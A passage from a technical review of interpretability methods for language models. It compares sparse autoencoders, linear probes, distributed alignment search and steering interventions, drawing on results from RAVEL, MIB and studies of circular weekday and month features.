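C²R cut absorption to about a third of the Batch TopK rate without worsening reconstruction. Matryoshka had even less absorption, but a slightly lower output score. The differences in splitting are within the uncertainty of the five runs. An average of 1.10 entries per letter means that about three of the 26 letters had a second entry, so splitting was mild on this test even without C²R.

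The absorption rate depends heavily on the model. For Batch TopK, it was 0.147 on Llama-3-8B but 0.007 on Qwen3-8B. C²R and OrtSAE both train their dictionary entries to be orthogonal, so the low cosines between those entries do not show that the network's own feature directions are orthogonal. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct features whose directions are similar.

### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

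If a sparse autoencoder found the network's true features, a second training run should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They matched the entries of two dictionaries one to one and counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

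The two runs shared 42% of about 32,000 entries for the small language model Pythia-160M and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in any one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and larger TopK budgets reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones.

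Some entries that appeared in only one run were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The closest entry in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 to it and responded to something unrelated. A single run can therefore miss features that a person would recognise.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each entry reappears in other runs. The average was about 75%, with most entries reappearing in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. This average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the model is different, the dictionaries are smaller, and an entry only needed a similar decoder vector in another run to count as reappearing.

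The unstable entries were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic descriptions of 39% of the unstable entries and 11% of the stable ones. Removing unstable entries also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many.

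The decoder vectors of the unstable entries occupy a similar region of activation space from one run to the next, so these entries are not simply noise. A classifier trained to recognise unstable entries by their decoder vectors in one dictionary worked almost as well in another. This resembles the rotation of two Gaussian factors, where the data determine the plane but not the axes within it. However, the shared region is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the total. Even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance of evenly spread vectors.

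#### When two entries count as the same

Whether two dictionaries agree also depends on whether their decoder vectors or their activations are compared. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that neither kind of similarity constrains the other, even when both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly. For instance, one dictionary may have an entry for "red", and another may split it into entries for red triangles and red circles, which have the same decoder vector but are never active together. Conversely, two entries with perpendicular decoder vectors can be active on exactly the same inputs.

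Suvorikova and colleagues measure the similarity of activations as

E[h_j h_k]/√(E[h_j²]·E[h_k²]).

In the example, this is 0.71 between "red" and each of its halves if the halves have the same average squared activation. With three equal parts it would be 0.58, while the cosine of the decoder vectors would still be 1.

One method compares whole dictionaries by redistributing the energy of one dictionary's entries to match the other's, moving it between entries that are as similar as possible overall. One entry's energy may go to several partners. Two dictionaries for a tiny model trained on children's stories each had an entry for words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned almost 99% of the first entry's energy to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second entry's total. The second entry therefore covers more than the first, which a yes-or-no matching would not show.

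Across GPT-2 and two other small language models, the weakest entries, which together carry 10% of the energy, caused 28 to 40% of the disagreement. The strongest, which carry half of the energy, caused 16 to 29%. This agrees with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that the entries that change between runs contribute little individually. The total disagreement is harder to interpret because it depends on the text used for the comparison and on a smoothing setting in the calculation.

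### New combinations of features

Superposition is another reason linear probes can fail on new combinations of features. For the three features in the plane, suppose that training inputs contain features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3, but never 1 and 3. A probe for whether z₁ is above 0.5 can compute z₁ − z₃ with a threshold of 0.5 and make no errors in training, because z₃ is zero whenever feature 1 is active. When features 1 and 3 occur together, its output is positive only if z₁ exceeds z₃ by more than 0.5. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it misses three quarters of the positive cases.

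No better weights exist for all three pairs, because the boundary z₁ = 0.5 has a corner. It runs parallel to a₂ when feature 2 is the other active feature and parallel to a₃ when feature 3 is. Subtracting the smallest strength still recovers z₁ for the new pair.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues simulated the same problem with 50 to 10,000 features. Feature 1 occurred only with features from one half of the list in training, and only with features from the other half in testing. They compared FISTA, an algorithm that searches for a separate code for each input, with linear probes and sparse autoencoders. FISTA starts with all strengths at zero, then repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error and moves each one slightly towards zero. The same logistic classifier then predicted the label from every method's codes.

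With the true dictionary, FISTA gave about 97% accuracy on new combinations at every size, so superposition does not make the task impossible. When FISTA also had to learn the dictionary, accuracy was 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for the linear probe. Above 500 features, it was less accurate than the probe. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over a probe on the raw activations at any size.

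To test whether the encoder or the dictionary caused the autoencoders' failure, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This did not meaningfully improve recovery, which suggests that the learned directions were wrong. More data did not fix the autoencoders either. By contrast, with 100 features in 47 dimensions, 1,000 examples were enough for FISTA with dictionary learning to match the true features almost perfectly.

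One proposal is to keep searching for a separate code for each input and to find better ways of learning large dictionaries. Learning large dictionaries remains an unsolved problem. In simulations with 5,000 features, the directions learned alongside FISTA had a cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones. The simulations assume that activations are an exact sum of features, which is at best approximately true of real networks.

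On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, the method classified texts slightly more accurately than the alternatives. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 95.8% with the codes from FISTA, 95.6% with a linear probe and 94.6% with a TopK autoencoder. But the test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds combinations of concepts in natural language, so nobody has yet tested the predicted advantage on real text.

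### What reconstruction and sparsity do not measure

The coloured shapes show that a dictionary can reconstruct perfectly and be as sparse as possible without separating the factors. When reconstruction is imperfect, we also can't tell from the average error which information was lost. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1). One reconstruction stretches the first input to 1.5 times its length, and another does the same to the second. Both have a squared error of 0.25 and one active entry per input, but each distorts a readout that the other preserves.

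Deshpande then trained dictionaries on GPT-2 with an extra term penalizing the difference between linear probes' predictions from the original and from the reconstruction. In three runs, this difference fell by about 11% without making the reconstruction worse. On a Pythia model, however, probes restricted to a few entries did not improve. A reconstruction can thus preserve more of the information that linear probes use without concentrating each concept in fewer entries.

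SAEBench is a public collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. It covers reconstruction, splitting, absorption, and probes limited to a few dictionary entries. Another test has a language model describe an entry and predict where it will be active. Others switch entries off to see whether this removes an unwanted correlation from a classifier, or affects one concept without affecting the rest. RAVEL checks whether one attribute of a word can be changed while its other attributes stay the same.

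These tests can reveal differences between dictionaries that reconstruction cannot. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, Batch TopK and C²R had nearly identical output scores and the same description score (0.93), but their absorption differed by a factor of three. Matryoshka had the lowest output score but did best on the test that removes unwanted correlations, scoring 0.12 compared with 0.10 for C²R and 0.04 for Batch TopK.

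The tests still depend on concepts that people have chosen and labelled. First letters are convenient because every word has exactly one, so the correct label is clear. Most of the entries in a dictionary of 65,536 have no such labels to check against, and a low absorption rate for letters does not guarantee that the dictionary separates other factors.

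## Whether directions in language models can be changed independently

A linear probe can find information in a layer that the rest of the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers can change the activations and observe how the output changes. If a language model stores a city's country separately from its language, some change to the activations for "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". Such a change may not exist even if a probe reads both attributes perfectly.

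### Reading and steering in the last layer

In the parallelogram, reading a factor and changing it required different vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) derives the same distinction for the last layer of a language model. As before, the probability of a token y after the text x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Pairs of words that differ in only one respect, such as "king" and "queen", define a concept. Two concepts are causally separable if either can change without the other. Gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist.

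Suppose that g(queen) − g(king), g(woman) − g(man) and the differences for all other female–male word pairs point in the same direction, γ_W. The log-odds of the female word in any pair are then proportional to f(x)·γ_W, so γ_W acts as a linear probe for gender on the context. A trained probe could also pick up features correlated with gender, such as language if French texts were more often about men. γ_W avoids this because it comes from word pairs that differ only in gender.

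Steering adds a vector λ_W to f(x). It increases the odds of the female word without affecting a separable concept Z only if

λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0.

If the gender step is (1, 0) and the language step is (1, 1), adding the gender step to f(x) raises the log-odds of the female word by 1, but it also raises the log-odds of the French word by 1. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log-odds of the female word by 1 without changing the log-odds of the French word.

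#### The causal inner product

A suitable inner product links the two vectors. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if it makes the steps of all causally separable concepts orthogonal. Training does not determine one, because it does not fix the angles between token vectors. They therefore assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept gives no information about a separable one. If a causal inner product exists and there are enough separable concepts to span the space, this assumption leads to a family of inner products. They use the simplest:

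⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(g)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(g) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, with every token counted once. The steering vector is λ_W = Cov(g)⁻¹γ_W. In the example with four words, Cov(g)⁻¹ is four times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so the gender step becomes (4, −4), which has the required direction. Apart from the factor of four, this is the inner product that made the parallelogram's directions orthogonal. The choice is partly arbitrary. In d dimensions, the family has d free parameters, and Park and colleagues have no principle for setting them.

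"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested its account of concept directions on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including verb forms, capitalisation and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, individual word pairs lined up with the average direction of the other pairs better than random word pairs did. Most concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, and many exceptions involved related concepts, such as two verb forms. After "Long live the", adding the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word. In similar contexts, adding the vector hardly changed the odds of "King" against "king".

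The steering result adds little to the orthogonality result. After the last layer, the model only takes a dot product with the token vectors, so adding the gender vector λ_W at that point changes the log-odds of "King" against "king" by λ_W·(g(King) − g(king)) in any context. This change is the causal inner product of the gender direction and the difference between the vectors for "King" and "king". The theory does not cover intermediate layers, where an intervention passes through further computation.

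#### Later support and criticism

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the account to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. Its experiments on Gemma and LLaMA-3 covered more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) also builds on the causal inner product, using it to place contexts and tokens in one space.

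The main objection is that the orthogonality may be uninformative. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it occurs almost everywhere, even where it should not. This is plausible, because Cov(g)⁻¹ whitens the token vectors, and even random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2 7B are nearly orthogonal, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.012. The larger inner products between related concepts are better evidence that the geometry reflects meaning.

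*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same. A claim about angles is meaningful only if the allowed transformations preserve angles.

### Changing a city's country but not its language

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests interventions inside the network. Its benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. The attributes for its 3,552 cities are country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

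The test uses an interchange intervention, which replaces part of an activation vector with the corresponding part from another input. For example, the model first processes "Tokyo is a large city", and the experimenter stores the vector h′ at the last token of "Tokyo". The model then processes "Paris is in the country of". At the same layer, the experimenter replaces the vector h at the last token of "Paris" with

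h + RRᵀ(h′ − h),

where the columns of R are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the supposed country subspace. The rest of h stays the same, and the model finishes its prediction. An advantage over adding an arbitrary vector is that the swapped part has a value that a real input produced.

Huang and colleagues compute two scores for each attribute. Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the other entity's value, here "Japan". Iso is the share of prompts about other attributes for which the answer stays correct for the original entity, such as "French" for the language. The overall score is the average of the two. An intervention that changes nothing scores about 50%, because Cause is 0% and Iso is close to 100% on prompts that the model already answers correctly.

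#### How the methods compared

Principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders find directions without attribute labels, and a linear classifier then selects the relevant ones. The linear probe in the comparison is used to find a subspace whose removal makes the attribute hard to predict. None of these methods chooses its directions based on the effect of an intervention.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with random perpendicular directions and replaces the model's activations along them with values from another input. It then compares the model's answer with the desired one and adjusts the directions by gradient descent, while the model's weights stay frozen. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced DAS to replace a brute-force search over groups of neurons. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task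 version that also penalises changes to attributes other than the target. The table gives overall scores in percent for LLaMA-2 7B, on entities or prompt templates that were not in the training data.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
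| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected neurons, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The sparse autoencoder and the linear probe did about as well as leaving the model unchanged. Multi-task DAS did best, but its training objective closely matches the score. It also needed far more than one direction per attribute, since even its smallest subspaces had about 160 directions, or 4% of the vector's dimensions.

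No supervised method fully separated country from language or latitude from longitude, but language and continent were separable. Separation improved with depth. For the country subspace found by multi-task DAS, Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

The failure to separate country from language may occur because the model stores them in overlapping directions. Or the model may store them separately but infer the language from the country in later layers, in which case changing the country should also change the language. An Iso score cannot distinguish these explanations because it counts every change in another attribute as an error.

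#### Newer models and methods

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared similar methods on newer models. One of its tasks, multiple-choice science questions, involves two variables, the position of the correct answer and its letter. Suppose one question has options A to D and the correct answer is C, while another has options W to Z and the correct answer is X. Swapping only the position from the second question into the first should produce B, because X is the second option in its list. Swapping only the letter should produce X. The table gives the percentage of swaps with the expected result, averaged over layers and test sets. Every method except DAS used a learned mask to select its neurons, components or dictionary entries.

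| Directions | Gemma-2 2B, letter | Gemma-2 2B, position | Llama-3.1 8B, letter | Llama-3.1 8B, position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 | 76 | 88 | 74 |
| Neurons | 82 | 63 | 85 | 69 |
| Principal components | 78 | 64 | 84 | 72 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 70 | 54 | 74 | 55 |

"Neurons" here means single coordinates of the vector passed between layers. They scored higher than the autoencoder entries in all four columns. DAS did not always score highest. For the carried digit in two-digit addition, it scored 54% on Llama-3.1, higher than the other methods, but 31% on Gemma-2, where the others scored 32 to 33%.

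Part of the autoencoders' disadvantage may come from reconstruction error. The other methods can convert a vector to new coordinates and back without loss, whereas an imperfect autoencoder alters the vector before any swap. Newer designs do better on RAVEL. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which varies the number of active entries with the complexity of the text, reports a score of 0.62, well above TopK and Matryoshka autoencoders with similar numbers of active entries. Scores also depend on how the entries to transfer are chosen. *SAEBench* (2025) trains a mask to choose them, whereas the 2024 results used a classifier, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

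### Weekdays and months on a circle

Days of the week and months repeat, so they fit a circle better than a straight line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped sparse-autoencoder entries with similar directions and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in the correct order. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months.

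Two separate features, such as latitude and longitude, can together fill a plane without forming a single two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. They ranked 1,000 groups by how nearly each met this condition, and the three GPT-2 circles came 9th, 15th and 28th. They found few other interpretable examples and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

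They then intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B as the models answered questions such as which day is two days from Monday. At the word "Monday", they moved the point on the circle to another day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this had almost as much effect on the answer as replacing the whole vector. The circle therefore carries enough information to identify the day. But the intervention removed any other encoding of the day, so it does not show how much the models normally rely on the circle.

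#### Circles that the model does not calculate with

Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 and converting 14 to February. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find subspaces for the results of month questions and of ordinary additions. Transferring the subspace activations from "6+8=" to a month question tended to produce "February". Transferring them from the August question to an addition made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all month questions, the expected sum appeared in more than 60% of transfers to additions. A circle of twelve months could not carry this information, because 2 and 14 are the same point on it.

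The sum also has a circular code, but with periods suited to decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that compute it. These neurons form one group per period, and the output directions of different groups are orthogonal. The model thus encodes a number as a sum of points on several circles in separate planes.

#### Separate subspaces that add

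Circles refute the claim that every feature has one direction. But, as with the rotation of an object, they are compatible with additivity. Engels and colleagues propose that an activation vector has the form

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …,

where each f_i is a feature with one or a few dimensions and the matrix V_i places it in its own subspace. Different subspaces are nearly orthogonal, and only a few features are active at once.

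*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tests this directly with weekdays and clock times in Llama-3.1-8B. In sentences that name both a time and a day, 99.8% of the variation among the average vectors for different hours lay outside the weekday plane. The researchers then had the model predict an hour after phrases such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day on the weekday circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step in the time direction, outside the weekday plane, made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. A complete test of independence would also check whether a step in the time direction leaves the predicted day unchanged.

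Ordinary text gave similar results. Gupta and colleagues took short web excerpts that ended in a weekday and substituted each of the other six days. Changing the context mostly moved all seven points together. Subtracting each context's average reduced the scatter around each day from 0.65 to 0.23 times the radius of the circle. Additivity predicts this shared shift, which accounted for about 87% of the squared scatter.

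Activations do not seem to fill the circle between neighbouring days. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift the activation towards the previous day, and suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When a sentence left open which of two days was meant, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle instead of along it. Steering to a point between Monday and Tuesday may therefore produce an activation with no clear meaning. Factors with continuous values, such as colour, may behave differently.

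### What a successful intervention shows

An intervention can change one behaviour without affecting another even if the representation is not additive. In the tetrahedron with coordinates (s, c, sc), where s is shape and c is colour, flipping the sign of the first coordinate turns a red circle, (−1, 1, −1), into (1, 1, −1). Later layers that read only the first two coordinates will process this vector as a red triangle. But a real red triangle is (1, 1, 1), so any behaviour that depends on the third coordinate will be wrong. A test that measures only shape and colour will miss this side effect.

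A trained intervention can also create a pathway that the network does not normally use. Suppose that a layer has two activations. The first is 1 for triangles and −1 for circles, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. The network carries the shape separately in a value r, which is also 1 for triangles and −1 for circles, and it answers "triangle" if r plus three times the second activation is positive. Swapping only the first activation between inputs has no effect. However, DAS could find the direction (1, 1)/√2. If the original input is a circle and the source is a triangle, swapping along this direction changes the activations from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The total becomes −1 + 3 = 2, so the network answers "triangle". The reverse swap also works, so the intervention has perfect accuracy even though neither activation contributes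 to the network's ordinary answers.

More flexible methods make the problem worse. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange interventions for any one-to-one translation of the activations, including nonlinear ones. Such a translation can turn the tetrahedron into a square, where shape is easy to swap, and then turn it back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that users of DAS treat a trained translation with low error as enough evidence that the network implements the proposed algorithm.

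The size of the intervention also matters. Feucht and colleagues could steer a model's answers to questions about months with directions learned from ordinary addition, which is good evidence that the tasks share a mechanism. But they had to enlarge the circular components tenfold, so the resulting vectors may have been unlike any the model normally produces.

Steering along control directions shows how much of an effect is specific to the chosen direction. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses random and orthogonal controls to test directions learned from the correctness of answers. On Llama-3.2-1B, steering had an effect of 10.0 percentage points along the learned direction, 2.1 along a random one and 3.2 along an orthogonal one. On Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding effects were 4.4, 1.6 and 0.3 points. These controls do not rule out an artificial pathway, because a random direction is unlikely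 to activate one.

Switching units off is a better way to check whether a model uses them in its ordinary calculations. In the example with two activations, setting both to zero would leave every answer unchanged. When Feucht and colleagues set their 28 addition neurons to zero, accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24%, so the model does use those neurons.
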